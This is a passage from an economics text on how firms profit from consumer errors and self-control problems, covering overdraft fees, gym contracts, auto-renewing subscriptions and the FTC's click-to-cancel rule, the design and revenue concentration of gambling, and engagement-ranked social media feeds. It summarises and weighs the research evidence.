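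A large bank can afford to do this because it also earns money from customers who never overdraw. The consultancy Oliver Wyman estimated that a bank made $720 a year in profit from the basic account of a heavy overdrafter and $57 from that of a customer who never overdrew. Some smaller banks depend on overdraft fees. According to Klein, First National Bank of Texas made more than 100 per cent of its profit from them in each of the seven years for which figures existed, so it lost money on everything else. A bank like this could not drop the fees without changing the rest of its business, so whether a bank can survive without them depends partly on what else it sells.

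Fee-free banks have survived, but overdraft fees persist in the rest of the market. Consumers' Checkbook's *Overdraft Fees Remain Costly* reports a survey in which 94 per cent of accounts still charged for overdrafts in 2025, and the average fee was $26.77. The CFPB had concluded that $5 would generally cover a bank's costs, including debts that customers never repay. JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo together collected $590 million in the third quarter of 2026, about as much as the rest of the 20 largest banks combined.

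About 9 per cent of accounts pay 79 per cent of overdraft and NSF fees, so their holders, who generally have lower incomes and credit scores, have the most to gain from switching banks. Klein observes that the fees did not seem to make customers leave for a better deal, and suggests that this was because most banks charged about the same, alternatives were scarce and many people did not realise that they were overdrawing. Several large banks now offer fee-free accounts, which gives customers more alternatives and a wider range of prices. But people who do not expect to overdraw still have little reason to choose a bank by its overdraft fee.

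## Gym memberships and automatic subscriptions

A gym's monthly fee is usually easy to see, but a new member can still lose money by misjudging how often she will go or how soon she will cancel. Overdraft fees, by contrast, affect people who were not thinking about them.

### Why gyms charge by the month

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004), in *Contract Design and Self-Control*, worked out which contracts a profit-seeking firm would offer to people with present bias. The contract depends on whether the product involves effort now and benefits later, like exercise, or pleasure now and drawbacks later, like gambling.

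Suppose a gym charges a monthly fee plus a price per visit, and a new member expects to go ten times a month but will go only four times. If the gym cuts the price per visit by $1, she expects to save $10 a month, so she will accept a monthly fee up to $10 higher. The cut costs the gym only $4 a month, as long as it doesn't lead her to go more often. The gym can keep cutting the visit price and raising the fee until visits are free, even though each visit costs it money for towels and staff.

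With tempting products, people make the opposite mistake and underestimate how much they will use them. Suppose a customer expects to borrow on her credit card four times a year but will borrow ten times. If the bank charges $1 more per loan, she expects to pay an extra $4 a year, so the bank can attract her by taking $4 off the annual fee. It then collects an extra $10 from her loans. This is one explanation for cards with no annual fee and high interest.

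Gym memberships and subscriptions usually renew automatically. Cancelling is a small chore with a delayed benefit, so it is easy to put off. A naive buyer expects to cancel promptly and therefore gives little weight to the later payments when she signs up. Competition may push the monthly fee down, but each gym still gains by charging nothing per visit and renewing memberships automatically.

A flat fee can also suit someone who knows she is present-biased. If her β is ½ and a workout takes 4.5 units of effort now and brings 10 units of health later, she values the benefit at 5 when she reaches the gym door. She would go in if the visit were free but go home if it carried a charge worth 1 unit, so she would pay in advance to remove that charge. DellaVigna and Malmendier show that present bias harms buyers in their model only if they are naive about it, so it matters a good deal whether gym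 members are.

### Members of three gyms

DellaVigna and Malmendier, in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, studied the records of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs between 1997 and 2001. At two of the clubs, a monthly contract cost $70 to $85 and renewed until the member cancelled in person or in writing. An annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee and expired after a year. Anyone could also buy ten visits for $100. Across the three clubs, 89 per cent of members started on the monthly contract.

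The main test uses 866 monthly members who paid full price or close to it. In their first six months, they paid about $75 and went 4.4 times a month, or $17.27 a visit. Eighty per cent of them would have paid less for the same visits with ten-visit passes. Over a whole membership, the average monthly member spent $1,423 and would have saved $614 with passes. Paying by the visit was a common option around Boston, where 82 of 97 clubs offered it.

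On average, members also took 2.31 full months to cancel after their last visit, at a cost of $187, and one in five took at least four months. People on the monthly contract paid extra to be able to cancel at any time, yet they were 17 per cent more likely than annual members to still be enrolled after the first year.

These members may have bought memberships to commit themselves to exercising. DellaVigna and Malmendier accept that this could explain why people pay $17 a visit, but they argue that it cannot explain the delay in cancelling. By their calculations, someone who foresaw their own moderate present bias would cancel within about five days of deciding to stop. Someone with a slightly stronger bias who did not foresee it would take about two months, as the real members did. In their survey at a Californian shopping mall, gym-goers expected to make 9.5 visits in the following month,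 more than double the average for the clubs' members. However, the survey had only 48 respondents, and they were not the members whose attendance was studied.

Sales pressure may explain why some people chose a monthly gym contract, but probably not why all of them did. Members of one health insurance plan had been told in writing that they could pay $6 per visit, yet those who chose the monthly contract paid an average of $10.31 per visit.

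The $614 may overstate the harm. It is based on the assumption that members would have gone just as often at $10 a visit, and members with present bias might well have gone less. The extra visits are worth something by the standard of those members' own long-run plans. The $187 that members paid after their last visit is stronger evidence of a mistake, because it bought no exercise.

### Subscriptions that people forget

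Companies now sell films, software, razors and newspapers on similar terms. Lawyers call this a "negative option". *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) defines it as any sales term that treats a customer's silence as consent to a charge.

*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) estimates how much sellers gain when customers let subscriptions renew by default. When a bank replaces a payment card, the customer usually has to give each subscription service the new details, and so has to decide whether to keep the subscription. The paper tracks about 635,000 subscriptions to ten large American services. In an ordinary month, about 2 per cent of a service's original subscribers left. In the two months around a card replacement, about 8 per cent left each month.

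From these figures they estimated that subscribers had, on average, an 18 per cent chance of thinking about whether to continue in a given month, ranging from under 5 per cent at one service to 50 per cent at another. They estimated that inattention raised revenue by an average of 87 per cent over what the services would have earned if everyone had decided afresh each month. The increase ranged from 14 per cent at the least affected service to 230 per cent at the most affected. Customers of the most affected service stayed for 14 months on average, but would have stayed for only four if they had been paying attention.

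The card data cannot distinguish people who forget to cancel from people who find cancelling too much trouble. A version of the model based only on the trouble of switching gives an even larger average effect, 120 per cent. A more serious limitation is that both versions take the initial subscribers as given. If people foresee that they will forget to cancel, some will never sign up for a service that relies on inattention.

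### Readers who saw it coming

Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, tested this with a large European newspaper. In 2018, nearly 1.4 million readers who reached its paywall saw a randomly chosen offer for a two- or four-week trial, either free or for €0.99. Some trials became paid subscriptions, whose price eventually rose to €34.99 a month, unless the reader cancelled by phone, letter, email or web form. The other trials ended automatically.

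Automatic renewal cut the number of readers who subscribed during the trial period by 35 per cent. By a rough calculation, it put readers off as much as a €4 increase in the trial price would have done. If readers had ignored the future, or had felt sure of cancelling in time, trials with and without automatic renewal would have been equally popular.

The readers who did accept it behaved much like the forgetful subscribers in the card data. About half of the people who took one of the two-week trials and were still subscribed afterwards did not open the site in the next two weeks. Miller and colleagues estimate that a little under half of readers are prone to inertia, and that such a reader has an 85 per cent chance each month of failing to cancel a subscription she no longer wants. But they estimate that only about 8 per cent of these readers are unaware of their inertia. Other versions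 of the estimate go up to 17 per cent, and all of them depend on a model fitted to a few thousand subscribers at one newspaper.

Naive readers were up to five times as common among those who accepted automatic renewal as among readers in general. Research on existing customers, such as the card study, therefore tends to overstate how naive the public is. The gym members may also have had a harder task, since they had to predict how much they would exercise as well as when they would cancel.

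Automatic renewal reduced the newspaper's subscriber numbers but apparently not its revenue. Over nearly two years, 23 per cent fewer people ever subscribed if their first offer had been a renewing one. Some stayed away even from ordinary subscriptions, which had the same terms for everyone, and the researchers interpret this as resentment. The renewing offers brought in about 2.5 cents more per reader, compared with average revenue of 29 cents per reader. By the sixteenth month this difference was no longer statistically significant. Miller and colleagues suggest that trials that end by themselves may serve the firm better in the long run. The subscription revenue doesn't show this, though it is plausible for a newspaper that also sells advertising.

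### Amazon Prime and the "click to cancel" rule

In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership for fast delivery and video. The FTC alleged that Amazon had signed up millions of people without their clear consent, and that it made members go through a long series of pages to cancel, a process its staff called "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war. Amazon denied breaking the law. In September 2025, a few days into the trial, it agreed to pay $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. Of this, $1 billion was a penalty and $1.5 billion was for refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. Amazon also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

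A 2024 letter from the FTC lists the Amazon case alongside one that accused Adobe, a software company, of trapping customers in year-long subscriptions with hidden fees for leaving early.

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires online sellers to offer a "simple mechanism" for stopping recurring charges. Stradling's *The Subscription Cancellation Gap* points out that the Act does not define "simple", while California and some other states have much more specific rules. In October 2024 the FTC tried to set a more specific national standard with a "click to cancel" rule, under which cancelling would have to be as easy as signing up. The rule also covered contracts signed in person, including gym memberships.

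A federal appeals court struck down the FTC's click-to-cancel rule in July 2025, before its main requirements took effect. Bode, writing in Techdirt, notes that gym companies, marketing firms and insurers had sued to stop it, and blames the judges' political leanings. The court's stated reason was procedural, and it did not decide whether firms should have to make cancelling easy. According to Mondaq's *Eighth Circuit Vacates the FTC's Click to Cancel Rule*, the FTC first estimated that the rule would cost the economy less than $100 million, but an administrative judge put the figure at $100 million or more. At that level, the agency has to publish a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives, which it had not done.

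Cities and states have continued to adopt click-to-cancel rules without a federal one. In July 2026, New York City announced a rule requiring subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*). Williams (2026), in *Why 'Click-To-Cancel' Rules Are Popping Up Across The US*, describes widespread support for such laws.

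These rules help people who have decided to leave, but not people who have forgotten that they are paying. Einav and colleagues think forgetting is probably the larger problem, though they call their evidence circumstantial. The newspaper experiment also suggests this, since in its model the hassle of cancelling is equivalent to only about 22 cents, even though readers had to phone or write. Einav and colleagues calculate that requiring subscribers to make an active choice every six months would remove 45 per cent of the extra revenue from inattention, but people who like a service would have to keep confirming that they want it.

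### Competing on easy cancellation

Strulov-Shlain, one of the researchers on the newspaper experiment, told his business school's magazine, Chicago Booth, that if a third of potential subscribers avoid automatic renewal, a company should be able to attract them by promising an easy exit. He said Netflix and Amazon let people leave easily because they understood that exploiting inertia was bad for long-term business. The FTC, however, alleged that Amazon knowingly made it difficult to cancel Prime.

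The gain from such a promise depends on how much a company currently earns from customers' inattention. In the newspaper experiment, offering trials that ended automatically brought in about 30 per cent more subscribers over the whole period than offering trials that renewed automatically. Suppose each of the ten services in the card study could attract 30 per cent more customers, as valuable as its existing ones, by letting subscriptions lapse unless the customer renewed. Only the service that gains 14 per cent from inattention would earn more. The one that gains 230 per cent would need more than three times as many customers to break even. Promising only easy cancellation would cost these companies less, because forgetful customers would keep paying.

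Naive buyers are sure they will cancel in time, so they see no value in a promise of easy cancellation. Sophisticated buyers value the promise but cannot easily check it until they try to leave. A company with a good reputation can probably make that promise more credibly than a new one.

Whether a company uses automatic renewal also depends on what its managers measure, and for how long. At the newspaper, the automatically renewing offers produced more paid subscription time for several months after the trial and fell behind only after about a year, so a six-month test would have favoured them. When Miller and colleagues calculated which offer each reader should get, the policy that maximised revenue gave automatic renewal to a large majority of readers, but maximising the number of subscribers meant giving it to only a small minority.

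Competition may lead firms to return some of the revenue from inattention to customers through cheap introductory offers, although firms can't cut the price of a trial that is already free. Neither the card study nor the newspaper experiment measured how much of this revenue customers get back this way.

The lawsuit against the federal rule suggests that many companies do not expect to profit from easier cancellation. The rule would have applied to their rivals too, so it would not have put any of them at a disadvantage, although they may also have objected to the cost of complying. Several other companies now offer to find and cancel a customer's unwanted subscriptions, as Galles would predict. Einav and colleagues point out that these companies sell the service by subscription.

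## Gambling and mobile games: revenue from heavy users

Bank fees and forgotten subscriptions depend mostly on mistakes, which customers can correct once they notice them. Machine gambling is closer to a true reward weakness, because many of those who lose the most know they are losing. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll interviewed such gamblers in Las Vegas for her 2012 book *Addiction by Design*. Mollie, the gambler Akerlof and Shiller describe, told her that she played to stay in a "machine zone where nothing else matters", not to win. According to MIT News' *Understanding gambling addiction*, most compulsive machine gamblers eventually recognise the machines' hold over them.

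### How the machines keep people playing

Schüll describes a gambling industry that tries to make people play faster and longer and spend more in total. A gambler who worked as a tax accountant told Schüll that she left slow machines for faster ones. Wins arrive unpredictably, which may be part of their appeal. A random number generator determines each spin, so past results don't help predict the next one.

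A near miss on a slot machine is a losing spin that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon. Manufacturers can weight the reels so that near misses come up much more often than they would by chance. The psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses keep people playing at no cost to the machine's owner. The evidence for this is mixed, though many people still believe it.

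In a much-cited experiment by Kassinove and Schare, near misses came up on 15, 30 or 45 per cent of spins. The researchers then stopped all wins and near misses and counted how many more spins people played. The 30 per cent group played about ten more, and the other groups played six or seven. Ghezzi and colleagues tried to repeat this and found an effect in only one of three experiments. In another well-known study, by Côté and colleagues, people played longer if they kept seeing near misses. But every win in the first part of that study had followed a near miss, so near misses predicted wins, which they don't do in a casino.

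Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, point out these problems and report their own tests on pigeons and students. After the wins stopped, 178 students kept playing for about as long whether they saw near misses or more obvious losses. The pigeons showed no clear difference either.

Near misses probably make people more eager for the next spin, but nobody has reliably shown that they keep people at the machine for longer. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani et al., 2017) reviewed 51 studies, of which nine found that near misses made people more motivated to play and only three found longer sessions. *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling* (Palmer, 2022) replicated earlier findings on motivation and speed, and also found that people bet more on the spin after a near miss.

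The evidence is stronger for "losses disguised as wins". *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* gives the example of a player who bets 1 cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back. She has lost 5 cents, but the machine plays much the same sounds and animations as it does for a win. In five of the studies that Barton and colleagues reviewed, players overestimated how often they had won. In *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour* (Scarfe, Stange and Dixon, 2020), players reacted to these results more as they did to ordinary losses when the machine played a negative sound instead. The machine's design helps to create the mistake, and a different design can reduce it.

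Fast play has a less certain effect on spending. *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* describes an experiment in which people preferred faster machines and played more games on them, but did not spend significantly more. In experiments described in *The Relationship Between Gambling Event Frequency, Motor Response Inhibition, Arousal*, when problem gamblers had to wait five seconds between bets, they kept playing no longer than other people, either because they had time to think or because the game was less fun.

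Features like these may explain only a little of what most gamblers do. Newall, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Could the provision of multiple game themes be a neglected gambling product*, cite a study of more than 40,000 online casino players in which eight design features explained 7.7 per cent of the variation in the number of bets. In their own experiment, they gave 990 British slot players £5 to keep or gamble on a game in which they would eventually lose all of it. A quarter did not play, and only ten people played until the money was gone. However, to protect people with high scores for problem gambling, the researchers had excluded them from the experiment. Results from people who can easily walk away may not apply to the much smaller group who provide most of the industry's revenue.

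### A few customers, most of the money

Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, analysed records that seven large companies gave them for 139,152 British accounts, covering the year to June 2019. The companies had 86 per cent of the country's online betting market and 38 per cent of its market for online slots, casino games and bingo. The researchers ranked customers into groups by how much they staked and calculated how much of the companies' revenue (stakes minus winnings) came from each group.

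| Customers ranked by amount staked | Minimum staked in the year | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | £70,176 | 37.4% |
| Top 5% | £12,420 | 66.9% |
| Top 10% | £4,568 | 79.0% |
| Top 20% | £1,389 | 89.2% |
| Bottom half | – | 0.5% |

People lose much less than they stake, because they bet their winnings again. The companies kept about 4 per cent of the money staked on slots, casino games and bingo, so a typical member of the top 1 per cent lost a few thousand pounds. Overdraft fees are about as concentrated among heavy users.

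These figures are for accounts, and one person may have several. Ghaharian, Peterson and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Across the Bettor-Verse* by using the bank records of about a million people who had signed up to a British credit-scoring service. Among the 650,502 who gambled in 2022, the median loss was £95, and the median gambler deposited about half a per cent of their income. About 3 per cent gambled far more than the rest.

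This concentration of revenue affects which customers a company designs for. Suppose an online casino has 1,000 customers and earns £100,000 a year from them, divided as in the table. The ten heaviest gamblers pay £37,400, while the 500 lightest pay £510 between them. If a new design made the ten heaviest spend 10 per cent more but annoyed the 500 lightest into leaving, the casino would gain £3,740 and lose £510. Its revenue would rise even though half its customers had left. If every customer had paid £100, the same design would have gained it £100 and cost it £50,000. The casino could adopt the new design without intending to target heavy gamblers, by running an A/B test and keeping the version that earned more.

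Makers of free-to-play mobile games face the same incentive if a few players make most of the purchases. Many of these games sell loot boxes, which contain a random virtual reward. *Online Gambling Detection Systems* describes a survey by Ling and colleagues of 699 adults who had bought loot boxes. Those with more severe symptoms of gambling disorder tended to use them in riskier ways. *Analysis of selected digital risks* reports a similar link but notes that the direction of cause is unclear. Loot boxes may encourage gambling, or people who already gamble heavily may like them. The correlation also doesn't show how much of a game's revenue comes from people with gambling problems, so the case against mobile games is weaker than the case against casinos.

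### How much comes from problem gamblers

Account records show who spends the most, but not who has lost control. American states estimate this by surveying people about their spending and symptoms. In Connecticut, the 1.8 per cent of residents with a gambling problem provided 21.5 per cent of legal gambling revenue (CT Mirror, 2024). Another 4.9 per cent were "at risk", and the two groups together provided nearly 71 per cent. In Massachusetts, the two groups' share of casino spending rose from 74 per cent in 2013 to 90 per cent in 2022, according to WAMC's *New report from UMass Amherst SEIGMA team examines a decade of casino* (2024). Much of the gap between Massachusetts's 90 per cent and Connecticut's 21.5 per cent comes from counting people at risk.

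The share of revenue that comes from people with a gambling problem also depends on the product. Slides from UMass Amherst on the Connecticut study put it at 12 per cent for the lottery, 21 per cent for online casinos, 37 per cent for physical casinos and 51 per cent for sports betting.

All these estimates depend on people's memory and honesty. Forrest and McHale cite a study that asked 514 customers of an Australian betting site how much they had won or lost there in the past 30 days. Only 4 per cent came within a tenth of the true figure. Estimates also depend on how the survey is carried out. *New GSGB data*, from the British campaign group Gambling with Lives, reports that a new official survey put problem gambling at 2.5 per cent, while older surveys had typically found about 0.5 per cent. Experiments commissioned by the regulator suggested that people had admitted less when an interviewer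 was present.

### Heavy spending and compulsion

Sales of harmless goods are also concentrated among heavy buyers. In a study of 339 American companies that Forrest and McHale cite, the top fifth of customers provided 67 per cent of sales on average, compared with 89 per cent of revenue in British online gambling. In an old survey of American lottery players, the figure was 65 per cent, so lotteries resemble an ordinary business by this measure. Alcohol is more like online gambling, since the heaviest tenth of drinkers consume a large share of the total.

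Many heavy gamblers do not have a gambling problem. *Gambling consumption and harm* describes a Finnish survey in which 4.2 per cent of gamblers accounted for half of all spending, but only 29 per cent of these big spenders were problem gamblers. Some of the others may be rich, and some may just like gambling that much, as the theory of rational addiction allows. Ghaharian and two colleagues later studied 243,000 British gamblers. According to UNLV, their university, nearly a quarter lost enough to trigger proposed financial checks. This group accounted for about 92 per cent of spending and included both vulnerable people and others who spread their money widely.

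Gamblers' efforts to stop themselves are better evidence of compulsion than the amount they spend. Several British banks will block gambling payments if a customer asks, and customers who are happy with their gambling have no reason to ask. CARE's *Young adults at risk as World Cup fuels gambling surge* (2026) reports a survey by Nationwide, a building society, in which 74 per cent of 18- to 24-year-olds had used such a block. Of these, 59 per cent said it had stopped them from gambling further. The 74 per cent figure is surprisingly high, and relying on it without other evidence would be unwise. Most gamblers seem to have no such trouble. In a survey reported by SBC News (2026), 53 per cent said they gambled for enjoyment and 8 per cent said they did not always feel in control.

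*Gambling among indebted individuals* used the bank records of people in debt who had gambled in the past year. The median person paid €2,009 into gambling accounts, while the top 5 per cent lost an average of €77,422. Because everyone in the sample was already in debt, the records cannot show how often gambling caused the debt.

ACSH's *Betting on Indifference* reports that neither bankruptcies nor suicide rates rose in Massachusetts when casinos opened. This counts against the worst predictions of widespread ruin, although a state-wide total could easily miss serious harm to 1 or 2 per cent of residents.

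The evidence as a whole supports a narrower claim than one based on the 90 per cent figure. A minority of gamblers have lost control and want help to stop, and they provide perhaps a fifth of gambling revenue overall and about half of sports betting revenue. That share is easily large enough to influence how companies design their products.

### Legal sports betting in America

American states have recently made it much easier to gamble. According to Clark, thirty now permit online sports betting, and seven of these also allow online casinos. Clark describes a University of California San Diego study which found that legalisation raised state revenue but also led to more "irresponsible" gambling, defined as spending a high proportion of one's income, such as 10 per cent. The increase was larger among people with lower incomes. Few people would plan to spend a tenth of a small income on bets,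 though doing so is not proof of a mistake.

Legalisation seems to have brought in fewer new bettors than one might expect. In Connecticut, the share of people who bet on sports rose only from 8.4 per cent in 2008 to 10.2 per cent in 2023, because many were already betting illegally. New England Public Media (2024) reports that the Connecticut researchers argue that the fairly low rate of problem gambling shows that populations adapt to legal gambling over time. This argument extends the reply to Akerlof and Shiller, that consumers learn from experience, to a whole population.

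More recently, however, *Current Trends in Gambling, Sports Betting and Problem Gambling in Massachusetts, 2022-2024* (Volberg, 2025) found that problem gambling and harm to family relationships both rose among people who gambled at least monthly. Volberg surveyed online panels, which tend to overstate how common problem gambling is, but this matters less when comparing years. Two years may be too short for people to adapt.

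### Monopolies and firms that turn gamblers away

State lotteries help show whether competition drives exploitation. The Massachusetts Lottery has no in-state competitor and no shareholders, yet people in Massachusetts bet far more per person on their lottery than people in other states do (Massachusetts Budget and Policy Center, 2025). *Report Says Massachusetts Is Addicted To Gambling Revenue* (Joyce, 2025) adds that lottery spending is highest among lower-income residents. This suggests that a seller that needs money can market gambling hard without pressure from rivals.

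Public ownership doesn't prevent dependence on heavy gamblers either. Forrest and McHale cite a study of the online casino run by British Columbia's public lottery corporation, where the top fifth of players provided 92 per cent of revenue. The comparable figure for the competing British companies was 89 per cent. The two studies ranked players differently, so the small gap means little, but there is no sign that competition made the concentration worse. The Connecticut lottery's lower dependence on problem gamblers probably has more to do with the product than with who sells it.

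Competition makes it harder for gambling companies to limit their customers' losses. In 2022 Finland's state-backed monopoly stopped customers from losing more than €2,000 a month on online slots, but if a company with rivals did this, a customer who reached the limit could go elsewhere. Ghaharian and colleagues found that the heaviest British gamblers used five or six gambling businesses, while the median gambler used two. Germany's monthly deposit limit for sports betting therefore applies across all licensed companies.

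Some British gambling companies have turned away customers who lose heavily and stayed in business. Forrest and McHale report that one major operator cut the share of its income from "high spending customers" from 19 to 5 per cent in three years. The regulator attributed a fall of about 16 per cent in the large operators' revenue to their withdrawal from riskier customers. Their survival contradicts the claim that a firm must exploit its heaviest users or close.

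These companies were acting partly under pressure from the regulator and the government. The regulator had imposed £188 million in penalties between 2017 and March 2023, mostly for failing to check on customers who were losing large amounts, and the government was reviewing the law. Their main licensed rivals faced the same pressure, which reduced the risk of losing customers to them. Forrest and McHale also suggest that the companies may need growth abroad, including in newly opened American states, to replace the lost profits. If so, some of their restraint in Britain depends on finding new gamblers in other countries.

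Britain has tightened its rules for all licensed gambling operators. Since February 2025, they have had to check for signs of financial trouble when a customer's net deposits reach £150 in 30 days, according to IAGR's *Using financial risk checks to reduce gambling-related harms*. Common rules like this protect a cautious company from losing customers to licensed rivals, but not to unlicensed websites abroad.

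A gambling company also has fewer ways than a drinks company to replace the revenue from its heaviest customers. A brewer or distiller can earn more without selling more alcohol by persuading moderate drinkers to buy more expensive brands. Forrest and McHale point out that there is no premium version of a bet, because the odds define the product. To earn more from moderate gamblers, a company has to get them to stake more.

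## Social media feeds

Social media companies charge most of their users nothing. They sell advertising, so their revenue rises with the time people spend on the app, and they compete for that time. In the earlier models' terms, the visible price is already at its floor of zero, so competition can pass advertising revenue on to users only through fewer adverts or a better service. How well this protects users depends on whether the app they spend the most time on is also the one they value most.

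### Ranking by predicted engagement

A feed has room for only a few of the thousands of posts it could show. When a company ranks posts by predicted engagement, a statistical model uses what a user and similar people did before to estimate how long she will watch each post and how likely she is to like it, share it or comment. The company combines these estimates into a score for each post and shows her the highest-scoring posts first.

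Suppose a feed ranks posts by the number of seconds a user is expected to watch plus 20 times the chance that she comments. A friend's graduation video, with 15 seconds and a 10 per cent chance, scores 17. A stranger's angry rant, with 30 seconds and a 25 per cent chance, scores 35 and appears first. If she watches the rant to the end, similar posts will score higher next time, whether or not she was glad to have seen it.

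Researchers can test how far feeds ranked by engagement differ from what users say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) asked Twitter users about roughly twenty tweets each, then re-ranked the tweets by their answers. The ten tweets each user rated highest expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety, and less hostility towards opposing groups, than the tweets Twitter's engagement ranking put at the top. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), feeds that young adults curated themselves resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered feeds did.

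But building a good feed from what people say they want is hard. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes an experiment in which users approved detailed written accounts of their own preferences but did not prefer the resulting feeds to a simpler baseline. The interviews seem to have captured what people cared about but not which of those things mattered most to them. People may also describe the tastes they would like to have rather than the ones they do have. Engagement and stated preferences clearly differ, but neither is a perfect guide to what serves the user.

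A company that ranked posts by users' stated preferences would probably lose viewing time, at least at first, so the change would look like a failure in a short A/B test. Time that people spend beyond what they intended is rather like a hidden charge. Heidhues and colleagues showed that when prices cannot fall, firms have a reason to invent new hidden charges even if rivals will copy them. This may help explain why TikTok, Instagram and Facebook all have autoplay and infinite scroll, which loads new posts for as long as the user keeps scrolling.

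### Paying people to use their phones less

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, measured how much social media use people would rather avoid. They define digital addiction as a combination of habit and poor self-control. In their model, a person thinking ahead values x hours of use at u(x), but when the time comes she acts as if it were worth

u(x) + γx

where γ is the strength of temptation. If γ is above zero, she uses the apps more than she would have chosen in advance. Use also builds up a habit, which makes later use more attractive. Becker and Murphy's rational addict has the habit but no temptation, so the researchers needed to measure the two separately.

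Researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in spring 2020 and installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day. To measure habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants a bonus of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over a three-week period, and announced it three weeks before the period began.

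| Three-week period | Effect of the bonus on daily use |
|---|---|
| After the announcement, before the bonus began | −5 minutes |
| While the bonus was available | −56 minutes |
| Just after it ended | −19 minutes |
| The following three weeks | −12 minutes |

People kept using the apps less after the money stopped, which suggests that their earlier use was partly habit. They had predicted this accurately, yet they did little to weaken the habit before the bonus began. Their early response was 12 per cent of what the model predicts for somebody who takes full account of habits.

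To measure temptation, the researchers let a separately chosen group set daily time limits on any app. Changes took effect only the next day, and most users could not override a limit immediately. Users earned nothing for setting limits, but 78 per cent of the group still had limits tight enough to restrict their usual use in the final weeks. Being able to set limits cut use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks, although about half of that time went to other apps on the phone.

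Using the apps less also weakens the habit of using them, so the long-run effect should be larger. Allcott and colleagues estimate that without self-control problems, people would use the six apps for 48 minutes less a day, a 31 per cent reduction. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how habits fade. The participants were also volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and they set their limits by following instructions in the surveys.

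Most participants knew about their weakness. Those with neither the bonus nor the limits underestimated their future use by only 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent. Like the experienced payday borrowers, they mostly foresaw choices they would have liked to prevent, so telling them how long they spend on their phones would probably change little.

### Collective traps

Social media can also make people worse off even when nobody has a self-control problem. Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2026) define a "product market trap" as a situation in which many people feel pressed to use a product because others do, but would prefer that it didn't exist. With Leonardo Bursztyn, they ran an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. An early summary of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* reports that users wanted an average of $59 to deactivate TikTok and $47 to deactivate Instagram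 while others in their network kept using them. But they would have paid $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram.

These answers are consistent. If we set the value of a campus without the app at zero, the averages imply the following values for a typical user.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | $0 | $0 |
| Everybody uses it | −$28 | −$10 |
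| Everybody uses it except her | −$87 | −$57 |

Because her friends are on TikTok, she is $59 better off joining them, so she makes no mistake by staying. She may understand the app perfectly and stick to her plans. The harm comes from other people's use, which makes anyone who stays away worse off, largely through fear of missing out. The usual measure of consumer welfare counts the $59 as a benefit because it takes everyone else's behaviour as given. In the published version, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) find that welfare is positive by that measure but negative once they include the harm to non-users.

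A new competitor does not solve this problem. A student who moves alone to an app with a better feed still misses what her friends are doing on TikTok, so she will probably stay or use both. If the whole campus moves to the new app, anyone who leaves it will miss out in the same way. Competition also gives companies little reason to make life easier for people who stay off their apps, since the fear of missing out brings in users.

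Companies would also find it hard to sell an escape from TikTok. A thousand students might together pay $28,000 to be rid of it, but a company could sell them that only if it had a way to keep them all off the app. Each student would also do better by letting the others pay, as with the magazine that exposes a trick.

The results don't apply to everyone. In the early summary, 64 per cent of active TikTok users and 48 per cent of active Instagram users were worse off because the apps existed. Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media* gives 60 and 46 per cent from a later version. About half of Instagram's users would therefore be worse off if it disappeared. The participants were all students, whose friends live close together and use the same apps. Few people also have practice in valuing a campus without TikTok.

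### Well-being and apps that set limits

In Allcott and colleagues' first survey, 42 per cent of people said they used their phones the right amount, and only 19 per cent thought their phones made their lives worse. Using the apps less did little for well-being. The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. The limits raised it by 0.04, which could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement was in concentration and distraction, with no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, however, four weeks without Facebook did raise well-being.

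This is evidence against the view that feeds make most adults miserable. It is weaker evidence about teenagers, who were not in the study, or about a small group with severe problems. Experiments like these may also miss the benefit of escaping a collective trap, because the participants cut back while their friends kept using social media.

How much people value access also depends on how much of it they would lose. Students wanted $59 to give up TikTok altogether, while adults cut their time on six apps by nearly an hour a day for less than $2.50. A user may get a lot from the first half hour, when she reads her friends' messages, and very little from the last.

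If people want to use their phones less, we would expect entrepreneurs to sell them help, as Galles predicts for any weakness that people recognise. Entrepreneurs do sell apps that block other apps and websites, and Allcott and colleagues note that few other markets have produced such tools. But only 5 per cent of the people in their sample already used an app to limit their phone use. After three weeks with the experiment's limits, 58 per cent would give up some money to keep them for another three weeks, and the average amount was $4.20.

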